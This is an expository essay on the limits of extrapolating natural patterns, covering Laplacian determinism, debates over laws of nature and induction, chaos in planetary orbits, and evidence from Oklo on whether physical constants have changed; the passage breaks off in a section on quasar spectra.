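# Fixed laws, open futures and the forecasting of minds and machines

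## What the dispute is about

Scientists and philosophers have long asked how far people can extend a pattern in nature into the past and the future. The best-known answer comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in his 1814 *Essay on probabilities* imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every body at one instant, and could carry out any calculation. It could use one formula to describe the motions of the largest bodies in the universe and the lightest atom, and would see the future as plainly as the past. Laplace held that the path of a single molecule in air is as certain as the orbit of a planet, and that only human ignorance makes the two seem different. He thought astronomy gave people a feeble idea of such an intelligence, but that they would always remain "infinitely removed" from it.

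Laplace took his evidence from astronomy. The English astronomer Edmond Halley had recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same comet, and he predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would alter its path, and put its closest approach to the Sun near the beginning of April 1759. The comet came closest on 13 March, some weeks early, but Laplace counted the prediction as a success, and by any ordinary standard it was one. He then made a much larger claim, writing that the regularity astronomy finds in comets doubtless exists in all phenomena.

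What Halley did is called extrapolation, which means using a pattern found in one range of data to state values outside it. Extrapolation into the past is called retrodiction. Laplace's fixed-law view is that the same laws hold at all times and places and cover everything that happens, so a true pattern extends without limit into both the past and the future. The open view is a family of positions that each deny some part of this. A panel at the Institute of Art and Ideas in London, made up of the physicists Lee Smolin and Francesca Vidotto and the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke, summarized it as the view that the universe is a place of constant change and surprise, and that its future remains fundamentally open.

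### Four claims under one name

The word "open" is used for at least four claims: that the laws of nature change, that laws do not cover everything, that the range of possibilities grows, and that the future is not yet settled. People who hold one of these claims often talk as if it proved the others.

Smolin and the philosopher Roberto Mangabeira Unger argue that laws change, but it is not obvious what would count as a change. In *Could the Laws of Nature Change?* (2008), the philosopher Marc Lange imagines that two electrons a given distance apart repelled each other with one force during the first ten-billionth of a second after the Big Bang, and with a different force ever since. One permanent law might specify both forces and the moment of the switch, or one law might have expired and another replaced it. A law has changed only in the second case, but news stories about drifting physical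 constants usually describe something that fits the first case just as well.

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré thought the permanent-law reading was always the right one. He argued that any change must happen for a reason, and that the reason must lie in principles that stay the same during the change. In his view, those principles are the real laws, and the regularities that changed were only "resultants" of the laws and of temporary conditions. Lange finds the argument weak. Fundamental laws may have no explanation, in which case a change in them would need none either. A rule can also govern its own replacement, as Article Five of the United States Constitution does by setting out how to amend any part of the Constitution, including Article Five itself.

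Lange nevertheless reaches Poincaré's conclusion by a different argument. A law covers cases that never arose as well as cases that did. An early law about electrons would therefore cover what two electrons would have done at a later date, had they been there, and on that case it would contradict the later law. A defender of changing laws will want to restrict each law to the period in which it holds, even for hypothetical cases. Lange considers this proposal too, and his argument depends on whether he can reject it.

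The claim that laws do not cover everything could mean that each law holds only in some kinds of situation and nothing lawlike decides what happens elsewhere, or that the laws apply everywhere but give only chances. The claim that possibilities grow, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman defends for living things, has a weaker and a stronger version. Laplace could accept the weaker one, that a fixed set of rules keeps producing arrangements nobody has seen, as the rules of chess do. The stronger one is that nobody could list the possible arrangements beforehand, even in principle. That would refute Laplace, because his formula has to specify from the start which quantities it tracks.

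A determinist can agree that tomorrow's events do not exist yet and still hold that they can happen in only one way. An unsettled future undermines prediction only if more than one future could follow from everything that has happened so far.

All four claims are compatible, and most of them are independent. Laws might change on a fixed timetable, set by a supposed higher law, or meta-law, and Laplace's intelligence could still predict the future if it also knew the timetable. Laws that never change might still leave gaps or leave the future unsettled. Radium decays at the same rate in every century, yet on the usual reading of quantum mechanics nothing in the present state fixes when a particular atom will decay. The exception to this independence is that if the laws leave some events undecided, the laws and the present state together cannot fix the whole future. Even then, someone may believe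 that there are already facts about what will happen tomorrow, whether or not anything in the present produces them.

### What a law is, and what follows for tomorrow

A law of nature is a general statement that holds without exception in its domain and supports claims about what would have happened under other conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* illustrates the second requirement with the sentences "every gold sphere is under a mile wide" and "every uranium sphere is under a mile wide". Both are true, very probably for all time, but the gold sentence is true by accident, since someone with enough money and gold could have made a bigger sphere. Nobody could have made a uranium sphere that size, because uranium has a critical mass above which a chain reaction starts.

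Philosophers disagree about what makes the difference, and the disagreement bears directly on extrapolation.

One camp holds that laws govern what happens. The Australian philosopher David Armstrong took a law to be a relation between properties, so that, for example, being uranium necessitates being less than a mile across, while being gold does not. Tim Maudlin, an American philosopher of physics, treats laws as a basic part of the world and does not analyse them in terms of anything else. According to *Laws of Physics* (2023), the view is attractive because governing laws explain the patterns that people observe. Critics commonly object that Armstrong named a relation without showing that it necessitates anything. David Lewis, his chief opponent, remarked that calling something "necessitation" no more gives it the power to necessitate than the surname Armstrong gives a man big biceps.

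If governing laws exist and are eternal, the regularities observed so far will continue tomorrow. Armstrong thought this also gave people a reason to believe that they will. On his argument, the best explanation of why every observed F has been a G is that being F necessitates being G, and it follows that the next F will be a G too. Helen Beebee's *Necessary connections and the problem of induction* (2011) objects that the observations are equally well explained by the hypothesis that F and G have been necessarily connected *so far*, which leaves open that the connection might later end. Inferring that it will always hold requires assuming that the past is a guide to the future, which is what the argument was meant to establish. Armstrong's defenders reply that a timeless connection is the better explanation, and the debate continues.

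Lewis's own account instead starts with everything that ever happens, one local event after another, with no necessary connections between them. Many true systems of statements describe these events. A system is stronger the more it implies, but strength competes with simplicity. A list of every fact would be perfectly strong but not simple. The laws are the statements that belong to the true systems with the best balance of the two. The uranium sentence counts as a law because it follows from quantum theory together with facts about uranium. Including the gold sentence would make the system less simple and add almost no information.

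On this account, the laws of nature are the best summary of all of history, including the future. Tomorrow's events help determine the laws, so the laws cannot constrain those events. If the Sun fails to rise tomorrow, people were wrong about which summary was best. Philosophers call such views Humean, after the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, and critics have long suspected that a Humean has no good reason to expect anything.

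In *Induction and the Glue of the World*, Harjit Bhogal makes the suspicion precise by arguing that people do not, and should not, expect a pattern to continue when they think nothing explains it. Between 2000 and 2009, cheese consumption per head in the United States tracked the number of people who died tangled in their bedsheets, but no sensible person made forecasts from that correlation. Bhogal also borrows a case from Galen Strawson, in which a screen's pixels take random colours ten times a second and by pure fluke show a film of a woman entering a house and putting a kettle on. A viewer who knows how the screen works should not expect the film to go on to show the kettle boiling. If the basic regularities of the world have no explanation, the Humean seems to be in the same position as that viewer.

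Humeans can explain most ordinary patterns by fitting them into wider ones, without mentioning necessary connections. Beebee says a good explanation of why emus do not fly brings in aerodynamics and the wing a bird of that weight would need. The widest patterns cannot be explained this way, because there is nothing wider to fit them into. Bhogal concedes that most Humeans will dispute the simple version of his argument, but he thinks an amended version leaves them with a serious, perhaps fatal, problem. He also grants Beebee's point that believers in necessary connections cannot convert a determined sceptic. Governing laws provide a picture of the world on which it makes sense to expect tomorrow to be regular, though they do not prove that it will be, and Humeans may lack such a picture.

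Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, doubts that there are universal laws. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies as *Gmm′/r²*, where *m* and *m′* are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. If the bodies also carry electric charge, this formula no longer gives the force between them. Adding "provided that no other forces act" repairs the law, but it is then true of almost nothing. Lange makes a similar point with a heated metal bar, which lengthens in proportion to its rise in temperature unless someone is hammering on the ends. Cartwright holds that the truths behind such formulas concern the powers things have, which other powers can mask. She describes the world as a whole as "dappled", a patchwork of local order.

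The philosophers John Earman and John Roberts answer that Newton's law describes only the gravitational part of the force, and so has no exceptions. Cartwright denies that this part exists and holds that only the total force is real. In *The Lawless Frontier*, a hostile review of a collection that Cartwright edited with Keith Ward, Daniel Gelernter (2017) replies that by this reasoning two fat men on one set of scales would have a combined weight but no individual weights. His objection works against the claim about forces, but it does less damage to the more modest and more useful part of Cartwright's position, which is that somebody who applies a law outside the laboratory has to know what else is going on. On a patchwork view, a prediction for tomorrow is good where the conditions for some local law will hold, and elsewhere there is no law to appeal to.

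### Determinism and prediction, laws and trends

Determinism is the thesis that the laws and the complete state of the world at one time allow only one future. An outcome is predictable if some actual predictor could work it out before it happens. Laplace's story makes determinism and predictability easy to confuse, and the philosopher Karl Popper even defined determinism in terms of prediction. Carl Hoefer, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, argues that for finite beings inside the world the two have no logical connection. A deterministic world can be unpredictable to every predictor in it, because none has enough computing power to work out the world's future before it happens, and because in chaotic systems a tiny error in the starting values soon makes the forecast useless. A world can also be predictable without being deterministic. For example,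 a casino's yearly takings are easy to forecast even if every spin of the wheel is pure chance.

Hoefer's entry also shows how complete a description determinism requires. To fix what happens on Earth a month from now, the description of today's state must cover a sphere one light-month in radius. The solar system alone is not enough, because light now beyond the planets could reach Earth within the month and affect what someone does. A woman might see a bright star, for example, and decide to stay outside. The philosopher Jenann Ismael adds that the description must also include the clause "and nothing else", to rule out interference from anything it omits. Real forecasts almost never include a defensible clause of this kind.

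In most deterministic physical theories, the present state fixes the past as firmly as it fixes the future, so retrodiction is on the same footing as prediction. Determinism can also fail only slightly. If new particles appeared without cause once every thousand years in each large region of space, determinism would be strictly false, but nearly every forecast would still be correct.

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper criticized thinkers who claimed to have discovered the laws of history for a different confusion, between laws and trends. A trend, such as population growth (one of Popper's examples), is a pattern in past data that lasts only while the conditions producing it last. It may hold for centuries and then end within a decade without violating any law of nature. Popper complained that believers in historical laws treated trends as unconditional and could not imagine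 the conditions changing. He did not object to explaining trends, or even to relying on them for a while.

Poincaré's word "resultant" describes the same structure in physics. On Earth, falling bodies accelerate at about 9.8 metres per second squared, and schoolbooks call this Galileo's law. It follows from the law of gravitation and the Earth's mass and radius, and it would fail on a heavier or lighter planet. Anyone who extends it has to know which of these factors will stay the same.

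### Two formulas for the same past

Hume's problem of induction underlies this dispute. Induction is any inference that goes beyond the evidence, typically from observed cases to unobserved ones. In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, the philosopher of science John Norton presents Hume's reasoning as a fork, with logic and experience as the two possible ways to justify the belief that the future will resemble the past. Pure logic cannot justify it, because we can imagine without contradiction that the future will be different. Experience cannot justify it either, because any argument from experience already assumes it. Popper recast this circle as an infinite regress, in which each rule used to justify another needs a justification of its own.

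The American philosopher Nelson Goodman found a version of Hume's problem that troubles even people who have no doubt that the Sun will rise. It shows that "the future will resemble the past" is compatible with more than one future. Suppose the first four values of a quantity are 2, 4, 8 and 16. One observer thinks that the quantity doubles each time, giving 2ⁿ for the *n*th value. Another proposes (*n*³ − 3*n*² + 8*n*)/3, which gives the same four values.

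| *n* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2ⁿ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 1,024 |
| (*n*³ − 3*n*² + 8*n*)/3 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 30 | 260 |

The two formulas agree on the four observed values. They differ by two at the fifth value and by a factor of almost four at the tenth, and they also give different values for the place before the record began. More data would eliminate one of them, but no amount of data would eliminate every alternative. For example, adding the term *c*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4) to 2ⁿ leaves the first four values unchanged, because the term is zero there, but makes the fifth value 32 + 24*c*, which can be any number depending on the choice of *c*.

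Goodman's own example used the colour "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before some future time *T* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *T* and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The same record thus supports both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the first implies that emeralds first examined after *T* will be green and the second implies that they will be blue.

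Simplicity depends on the vocabulary one starts from. Goodman used this point to answer an objection he had foreseen, that "grue" is a contrived word with a date hidden in it. Its partner, "bleen", applies to things that are blue if examined before *T* and green otherwise. Somebody brought up on grue and bleen would have to define "green" as grue if examined before *T* and bleen otherwise, so to them "green" would be the word with a date in it.

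Goodman concluded that only lawlike statements, those that would be laws if they were true, gain support from their instances. For example, if the first nine of ten tosses of a fair coin come up heads, the probability that all ten are heads rises from about one in a thousand to one half. But it rises only because nine chances to fail have passed, and the tenth toss is no likelier to be heads than before. Yet Goodman's rule is too strict as stated. If the first fifty men checked in a room of a hundred turn out to be third sons, it is reasonable to think it more likely that the fifty-first is one too, even though the men are probably there because someone invited third sons, not because of a law of nature.

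### Norton's local facts

That last thought is close to Norton's general answer in *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003). He compares two inferences: some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples do; and some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples do. They have the same form, but chemists rely on the first and would reject the second. The Victorian philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that anyone who could explain such contrasts would have solved the problem of induction.

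Norton's explanation comes from chemistry. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. A fact of this kind about the subject matter licenses an induction, but only as far as the fact holds, hence his slogan, "All induction is local." Norton writes "generally" because there are exceptions even among elements. Sulphur, for example, has several solid forms with different melting points.

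Attempts to replace these facts with a universal rule face a dilemma. "Nature is uniform" is false as it stands, because nature is uniform only in some respects, and specifying those respects means bringing in particular facts. Bertrand Russell did this when he included a postulate excluding action at a distance among his postulates for induction. Norton points out that, if the postulate covers all induction, nobody could learn from experience in a universe where distant things acted on each other directly. The philosopher W. V. Quine's answer to grue, that green is a natural kind and grue is not, has the same problem, because scientists rely on their best current theories to find out which kinds are natural.

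Both formulas in the table give 2, 4, 8 and 16, and nothing in those four numbers favours either formula. If they are counts of bacteria that each split in two every hour, cell division justifies the doubling formula for as long as the food lasts. But they are also the greatest numbers of regions into which one, two, three and four spheres can divide space. For spheres, the cubic formula is the right one, and five spheres make at most 30 regions, not 32. (The cubic formula fails for zero spheres, where it gives no regions instead of one, the whole of space.)

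An obvious objection is that the licensing fact about elements is itself general and chemists learned it by induction, so Hume's regress appears to start again. Norton answers in his later book that the parts of a mature science support one another, so tracing the support for a fact leads to other results in the science rather than to ever more general principles. He adds that investigators can adopt a hypothesis provisionally and go back to test it. Some of this support is circular, but he argues that the circles are harmless unless someone shows otherwise. This will not satisfy a sceptic who doubts all of science at once. *The Facts of the Matter* (2022) raises a different objection, that the main disputes among theories of induction are about standards and aims, or what an inference ought to achieve, and that no material fact can settle them.

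Neither objection makes Norton's account much less useful for judging a forecast. Someone using the account looks for the fact that would make the pattern likely to continue, and can do so without choosing between the fixed-law and open views. If that fact is a fundamental law, the pattern may extend without limit, but if it is a supply of food, the pattern will stop when the food runs out.

### Questions for any extended pattern

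A failed forecast is weaker evidence about the nature of laws than people on both sides tend to think. When a trend ends because the conditions behind it have ended, defenders of fixed laws can explain the failure as easily as defenders of open futures can. Anyone can follow Poincaré afterwards and posit a deeper law that never changed, but this explanation deserves credit only if someone can state that law and test it. It is just as easy to say after a surprise that the future was open. That claim is more convincing when a predictor with the right laws and excellent data would still have missed the outcome.

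To judge a particular case, we need to know whether the forecaster extended a law, a trend or only a curve drawn through points. We also need to know why they expected it to continue, which fact, if any, justified that expectation, and how far it held, both backwards and forwards. Finally, we need to know why it stopped holding. The cause might be an error in the starting values, a condition that lapsed, a formula that had only ever been accurate over part of its range, or something nobody could have anticipated.

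## The orbits of the planets

The planets are the best case for the fixed-law view because they are a few bodies moving through nearly empty space under one dominant force, and astronomers have records of them going back more than two thousand years. In *Is the Solar System stable?*, the astronomer Jacques Laskar (2012) counts their motion among the best-modelled problems in physics.

He also describes an early case in which a law predicted better than a fitted curve. Eighteenth-century astronomers who compared old and new observations found that Jupiter had been speeding up and moving closer to the Sun, while Saturn had been slowing down and moving away. Halley added a term to his tables to allow for this, which grew with the square of the time. If taken literally, the term meant that the two planets would keep drifting for ever.

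In 1776 Laplace calculated that the planets' pulls on each other should cause no lasting drift of this kind, and he suspected that passing comets caused it. About ten years later he found that Newton's law explained the drift. Jupiter goes round the Sun almost exactly five times while Saturn goes round twice, so their pulls keep recurring in nearly the same places and add up. Laplace's figures give yearly motions of 109,182 arcseconds for Jupiter and 43,966.5 for Saturn (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Twice Jupiter's motion is 1,468.5 arcseconds less than five times Saturn's, and at that rate the difference takes about 880 years to grow to a full circle. For half of this cycle Jupiter speeds up while Saturn slows down, and for the other half they do the reverse.

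Halley had mistaken part of an oscillation for a permanent drift. Laplace's formulas matched observations from 1582 to 1786 to within 2 arcminutes, whereas Halley's tables were off by as much as 20. Laplace's formulas also retrodicted two Babylonian observations, with an error of 55 arcseconds (an arcminute is 60 arcseconds) for Saturn in 228 BC and 5 arcseconds for Jupiter in 240 BC.

### Neptune and Vulcan

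Uranus, which William Herschel discovered in 1781, was the next planet found to stray from its calculated path. Either something unseen was pulling on it or Newton's law was wrong at that distance. *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017) quotes the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier in 1846 calling a change to the law of gravitation a last resort, allowed only after astronomers had examined every other cause and found it inadequate. He therefore assumed the law was correct and used the irregularities in Uranus's motion to calculate the position of an unknown planet. That same year, Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest, observing from Berlin, found Neptune within one degree of that position, as *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity* recounts.

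Le Verrier then applied the same reasoning to Mercury. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun, its perihelion, moves slowly round the Sun, mainly because other planets pull on Mercury. In 1859 he found that it was moving 38 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) per century too fast. He proposed another unseen planet, inside Mercury's orbit, which came to be called Vulcan. In 1882 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb raised the figure for the excess motion to 43 arcseconds per century.

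Several observers claimed to have seen Vulcan. According to *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (2014), the search for it was part of the reason for eclipse expeditions in 1901, 1905 and 1908, but nobody ever produced credible evidence of the planet. Other astronomers tried altering the law of gravitation instead. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his theory of gravity, general relativity, gave the missing 43 arcseconds without an extra planet. Modern calculations using data from space probes confirm the theory's value for the perihelion motions to within a few parts in 100,000.

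Le Verrier had used the same method twice and been right once. He needed someone to check each prediction with a telescope, because an unexplained motion can result from either an undiscovered body or an error in the law of gravitation, and his calculations could not show which.

Neither episode supports the idea that laws change. Mercury had presumably always moved as Einstein's theory describes, and Newton's formula was only a very good approximation. Poincaré's strategy of looking for a deeper law behind an apparent failure deserves credit here, because Einstein could state the deeper law exactly and others could test it.

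### From 15 metres to 150 million kilometres

Laplace and his colleague Joseph-Louis Lagrange believed they had also shown that the Solar System is stable, but their proof used a simplified version of the equations. In 1841 Le Verrier found that the terms they had left out made a significant difference, so astronomers could not rely on their solution indefinitely. Poincaré later proved that no formula of the kind astronomers wanted could describe, for an unlimited time, the motion of three or more bodies that attract each other. He did not say how long the existing approximations would stay accurate, but he thought they were good enough for practical purposes.

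In 1989 Laskar calculated how the planets' orbits change over 200 million years. Computers of the time could not follow every revolution of every planet for that long, because Mercury moves so fast that the calculation has to advance in steps of about half a day. He instead averaged out the revolutions and wrote equations for the slow changes in the shape and tilt of the orbits. These equations had 153,824 terms, but he could advance them 500 years at a time, so the calculation took only a few hours. He found that the inner planets are chaotic, meaning that paths that start from almost identical positions separate exponentially, even though each path follows the equations exactly.

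For the Earth, an error in position grows roughly tenfold every 10 million years. If the error today is *d*, then after *t* million years it is about *d* × 10^(*t*/10). Starting from 15 metres, this gives:

| Millions of years from now | 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the Earth's position | 15 m | 150 m | 1,500 km | 150 million km |

The last figure is the distance from the Earth to the Sun. By then a forecaster cannot tell which side of the Sun the Earth will be on, and the formula stops applying because the error cannot grow beyond the size of the orbit.

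Better measurement extends the forecast only a little, because every extra 10 million years requires one more correct decimal place. Forecasting 200 million years ahead with the same final error would require knowing today's position to within 1.5 billionths of a metre. For 300 million years, the initial error would have to be far smaller than a proton. This obstacle comes from imprecise starting values, so it differs from computational irreducibility, where there is no shortcut to the outcome even with perfect starting values.

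Laskar's colleagues were slow to believe him. In *Michel Henon and the Stability of the Solar System* (2014), he recalls that a national committee was considering him for promotion shortly before his paper appeared. Its members said that if the result were true, people would already know it, and that the stability of the Solar System had been well known since Laplace. Within three years, other astronomers had confirmed the chaos by integrating the full equations directly.

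### Two and a half thousand futures

Once a single forecast becomes useless, astronomers can still run many and count the outcomes. In 2009 Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau published 2,501 simulations of the next 5 billion years, roughly the time left before the Sun becomes a red giant. The simulations began from slightly different positions, all compatible with the best measurements. In about 99% of the runs, the planets' orbits stayed much as they are now. In about 1%, Mercury's orbit became greatly elongated. Not all of these runs ended in a collision. *Long-term dynamics of the solar system inner planets* (2021) reports nine collisions between Mercury and Venus, six between Mercury and the Sun, and one between Mars and the Sun.

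In one run, the orbits of all the inner planets became unstable after about 3.4 billion years. Laskar and Gastineau computed 201 variations on that run, and in 48 of them the Earth collided with another planet: Mars in 29, Venus in 18 and Mercury in one. These collisions are less certain than the instability of Mercury's orbit. *Highly stable evolution of Earth's future orbit* (2015) reports 1,600 further simulations in which the Earth's orbit never became unstable, and raises the possibility that the earlier calculation may have lost accuracy when Mercury passed very close to the Sun. The count alone cannot settle the matter, because if the true chance were one in 2,501, a set of 1,600 runs would include no such case more than half the time.

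Einstein's correction to Newton's law makes a negligible difference to forecasts for the next century but a huge difference to Mercury's prospects over the rest of the Sun's life. When Laskar left general relativity out, the chance of a collision within 5 billion years rose from about 1% to 60%. Under Newton's law Mercury's perihelion moves by 5.15 arcseconds a year. Relativity raises this to 5.58, and the difference of 0.43 is the motion that Le Verrier attributed to Vulcan. Jupiter's perihelion moves by 4.25 arcseconds a year. The closer the two planets' rates are, the more easily Jupiter's small pulls can accumulate and stretch Mercury's orbit, so relativity helps to keep Mercury safe by moving the rates further apart.

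All these simulations treat the Solar System as isolated. Ismael's point that a complete description needs the clause "and nothing else" applies here, because other stars pass by. *The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future* (2025) adds these stars to the simulations. Nathan Kaib and Sean Raymond cannot know which stars will come close over the next 5 billion years, so they drew encounters at random from the known population of nearby stars, at a rate of about 19 per million years within one parsec (3.26 light-years).

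At least one planet was lost in five of 1,000 simulated futures with passing stars, compared with one in a comparison set where the stars had only a thousandth of their actual mass. These counts were too small to support a firm conclusion, so Kaib and Raymond ran 2,000 more futures, each with an encounter so strong that the Solar System has only a 5% chance of experiencing one like it. About 11.3% of these lost a planet. Multiplying the two percentages gives a 0.56% chance that a passing star will destabilise the planets, in addition to the 0.8–1% chance that earlier studies had estimated from the planets' effects on one another.

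Passing stars can also cause planets to collide or leave the Solar System. In one simulation, a star a quarter as massive as the Sun passed within 55 times the Earth's distance from the Sun after 1.3 billion years. All four inner planets eventually collided with another planet or left the Solar System. Pluto, which earlier studies had found perfectly stable, had a 3.9% chance of being lost. The Earth had about a 0.2% chance of being ejected or colliding with another planet. For most of the next 4 to 4.5 billion years, a passing star is more likely to cause a collision or ejection than the planets' pull on one another. Kaib and Raymond left out encounters with giant gas clouds, whose effect on the planets is unknown.

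### The same limit in the past

The equations work equally well backwards in time, but errors grow in that direction too. Laplace could check his formulas against Babylonian observations because the errors stay small over two thousand years. Kaib and Raymond (2024), in *Passing Stars as an Important Driver of Paleoclimate*, wrote that the Earth's past orbit can be calculated confidently for only the last 50 to 100 million years, and argued that passing stars shorten this limit by about another 10%.

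Researchers disagree about whether passing stars affect reconstructions of the Earth's past orbit. Zeebe and Hernandez (2025), in *No influence of passing stars on paleoclimate reconstructions*, object that the earlier model omitted the Moon and the slight flattening of the Sun. When they included both, they found no influence from stars over the past 56 million years in more than 400 simulations. They also simulated an extreme case in which the Sun-like star HD 7977 came within about 3,900 Earth-Sun distances of the Sun 2.8 million years ago, and found no discernible difference to the Earth's orbit over the past 70 million years. On this evidence, stars matter less to reconstructions of the recent past than Kaib and Raymond first thought, but chaos still limits how far back the orbit can be reconstructed.

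Geologists can recover part of the orbital history that astronomers cannot calculate, because the past, unlike the future, has left traces. The shape of the Earth's orbit and the tilt of its axis affect how sunlight falls on the planet, and ancient swings in climate often match changes in them. Sediments laid down under alternating climates form repeating layers. Where geologists can date the layers independently, they can measure the orbital rhythms of the period and reject computed histories that do not fit. One rhythm, a cycle of about 405,000 years in the elongation of the Earth's orbit, is steady enough to serve as a clock for rocks more than 200 million years old. The rocks cannot show where the Earth was in its orbit on a particular day, but they record much of the orbital change that affected the climate.

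### Whether the distant digits exist

If errors kept growing at Laskar's rate for 5 billion years, the Earth's position at the end would depend on roughly the 490th decimal place of its present position in metres. A determinist holds that this digit already has a value, though nobody will ever measure it. The physicist Nicolas Gisin doubts that it does. *Indeterminism in Physics, Classical Chaos and Bohmian Mechanics* (Gisin, 2018) argues that almost every real number contains an infinite amount of information, but a finite volume of space can hold only a finite amount, so a planet's position cannot be a real number with all its digits already fixed.

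He and Flavio Del Santo, a physicist in Vienna, developed this into an interpretation of classical physics in which the future is open. *Physics without Determinism* (Del Santo and Gisin, 2019) traces the supposed determinism of Newton's mechanics to a hidden assumption, the "principle of infinite precision", that every quantity has an actual value with infinitely many digits. Rounding to fractions would not remove determinism, because all the digits of a fraction are fixed too. They propose instead that when a quantity is written in binary, only its first digits are settled. The next digits have only a tendency to take one value, such as a 0.3 tendency to become 1, and beyond some point every digit is as likely to become 0 as 1.

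More digits become definite as time passes. Newton's equations stay the same, but in a chaotic system the later digits eventually determine where things go. Two solar systems that were identical today could therefore have different futures. This is the strongest kind of openness, because even Laplace's intelligence could not know a digit that did not yet exist.

Finite knowledge of a quantity does not make the quantity indefinite. If an astronomer knows the Earth's position only to within 15 metres, the Earth may still have an exact position. This refutes anyone who infers an open future directly from chaos. But Del Santo and Gisin need a different answer, because they argue from what space can contain.

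In *Should Classical Physics Be Interpreted Indeterministically?*, Wyman Kwok (2020) answers the claim that determinists must believe in physically real digits by distinguishing a quantity from the number that represents it. A pencil might be √2 units long in one system of measurement and have a quite different number in another, and nobody thinks all these numbers are physically present in the pencil. Its length can be perfectly definite without an infinite string of digits stored anywhere. This is a good answer, but it does not settle the argument, because some numbers do not depend on units. The ratio of the Earth's distance from the Sun to that of Mars is the same in miles and kilometres, and Kwok leaves open how much information a perfectly definite ratio would contain.

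The weaker point is the limit on information. Del Santo's *Indeterminism, causality and information* (2020) calls it "a very reasonable assumption", and he and Gisin support it mainly with the Bekenstein bound, a limit on how much information fits into a finite region. The formula for that bound contains Planck's constant, the basic constant of quantum theory. In a purely classical world the constant would be zero, so the bound would be infinite. The limit may be a good reason to doubt that the real world has infinite precision, but it gives little support to the claim that Newton's mechanics never had it.

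The analogy with quantum theory is looser than it looks. Fraser and Miller (2025), in *From Classical to Quantum Indeterminacy, and Back*, show that one can add the missing digits to a classical position without contradiction, but that quantum indeterminacy cannot be removed in the same way. The moment when a radium atom decays is therefore better evidence for an unsettled future than the 490th decimal of the Earth's position. Fraser and Miller also worry that the new scheme seems to need separate treatments for a quantity's settled and unsettled digits, whereas the equations of motion normally treat the quantity as a whole.

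Del Santo and Gisin acknowledge a related gap, which is that they have no settled account of what fixes the digits of a length, or when. Something must fix them and keep them fixed, because a second measurement has to agree with the first. *The open past in an indeterministic physics* (2022) extends the idea to retrodiction, with a model in which the connection to a once determinate past can become fully random.

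They designed their version of mechanics to make the same predictions as the standard one, and they accept that the observed results fit either version. An astronomer who agreed with them would still forecast the Earth's position only about 100 million years ahead, and would still estimate about a 1% chance that the other planets will disrupt Mercury's orbit.

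## The constants of physics

Astronomers who calculate the planets' orbits 50 million years into the past assume that gravity was as strong then as it is now. Physicists can test such assumptions because a change in one of the constants, the numbers in their equations that no theory predicts, would leave traces.

Physicists have most closely tested the fine-structure constant, written α, which sets the strength of electric and magnetic forces. It combines the charge of the electron, the speed of light and Planck's constant so that all the units cancel, leaving a pure number of about 1/137. This makes it a good constant to test. An apparent change in the speed of light might only mean that the clocks or measuring rods had changed, but that could not explain a change in a pure number.

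### A natural reactor in Gabon

In 1972 French nuclear scientists discovered that uranium from a mine at Oklo, in Gabon, contained too little uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. About 1.8 billion years ago this isotope made up 3.7% of natural uranium, compared with 0.72% today. That was enough for the ore to become a nuclear reactor, with water slowing the neutrons. The chemist Paul Kuroda had predicted in 1956 that natural reactors could form. According to *Fundamental constants* (2024), geologists have identified sixteen of them, and the output at Oklo was between 10 and 50 kilowatts.

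The evidence about α comes from samarium, a metal that uranium produces when it splits. One isotope, samarium-149, absorbs slow neutrons very readily. Ordinary samarium has about 0.9 atoms of it for every atom of samarium-147, but samarium at Oklo has only 0.02, because the reactor's neutrons turned nearly all of it into another isotope. In 1976 the physicist Alexander Shlyakhter realised that this ratio shows how fast samarium-149 absorbed neutrons when the reactor was running.

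That rate is very sensitive to α. Samarium-149 absorbs neutrons best at an energy of about 0.1 electronvolts, called a resonance. *Possible link between the changing fine-structure constant and the accelerating universe* explains that this energy is so small because two much larger effects, the electric repulsion inside the nucleus and the strong nuclear force, almost exactly cancel. *Variation of the constants in the late and early universe* estimates that the resonance shifts by about a million electronvolts multiplied by the fractional change in α. A change of one part in ten million would therefore move it by about 0.1 electronvolts, which is as large as its present value.

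The samarium shows no such shift. *The Constancy of the Constants of Nature* (2011) reports one analysis in which α was at most 2.4 parts in 100 million lower or 1.1 parts in 100 million higher than today, and another with limits of about 6 parts in 100 million either way. An earlier calculation that found a change treated the reactor as infinitely large, but a finite reactor built to the same specification could not have sustained a chain reaction.

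*Searching for variations in the fine-structure constant and the proton-to-electron mass ratio* (2012) raises a more serious objection. The resonance also depends on the masses of quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons, relative to the energy scale of the strong force, and it depends on them much more than on α. Oklo therefore limits α only if the quark masses stayed the same, which the paper calls a "wholly unjustified assumption". That seems a little harsh, because α and the quark masses would have had to change by just the right amounts to hide each other's effects, which would be a remarkable coincidence unless a theory required it. Strictly speaking, though, the samarium tests a combination of constants rather than α alone.

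### Quasars and clocks

Physicists can test whether α was different much further back in time by studying light from quasars, the very bright centres of distant galaxies. On its way to Earth, the light passes through clouds of gas whose atoms absorb particular wavelengths, leaving dark lines in the spectrum. The spacing of these lines depends on α. Astronomers can distinguish a change in α from the expansion of the universe because a change in α would shift the lines of different metals by different amounts, while expansion stretches all wavelengths by the same factor.
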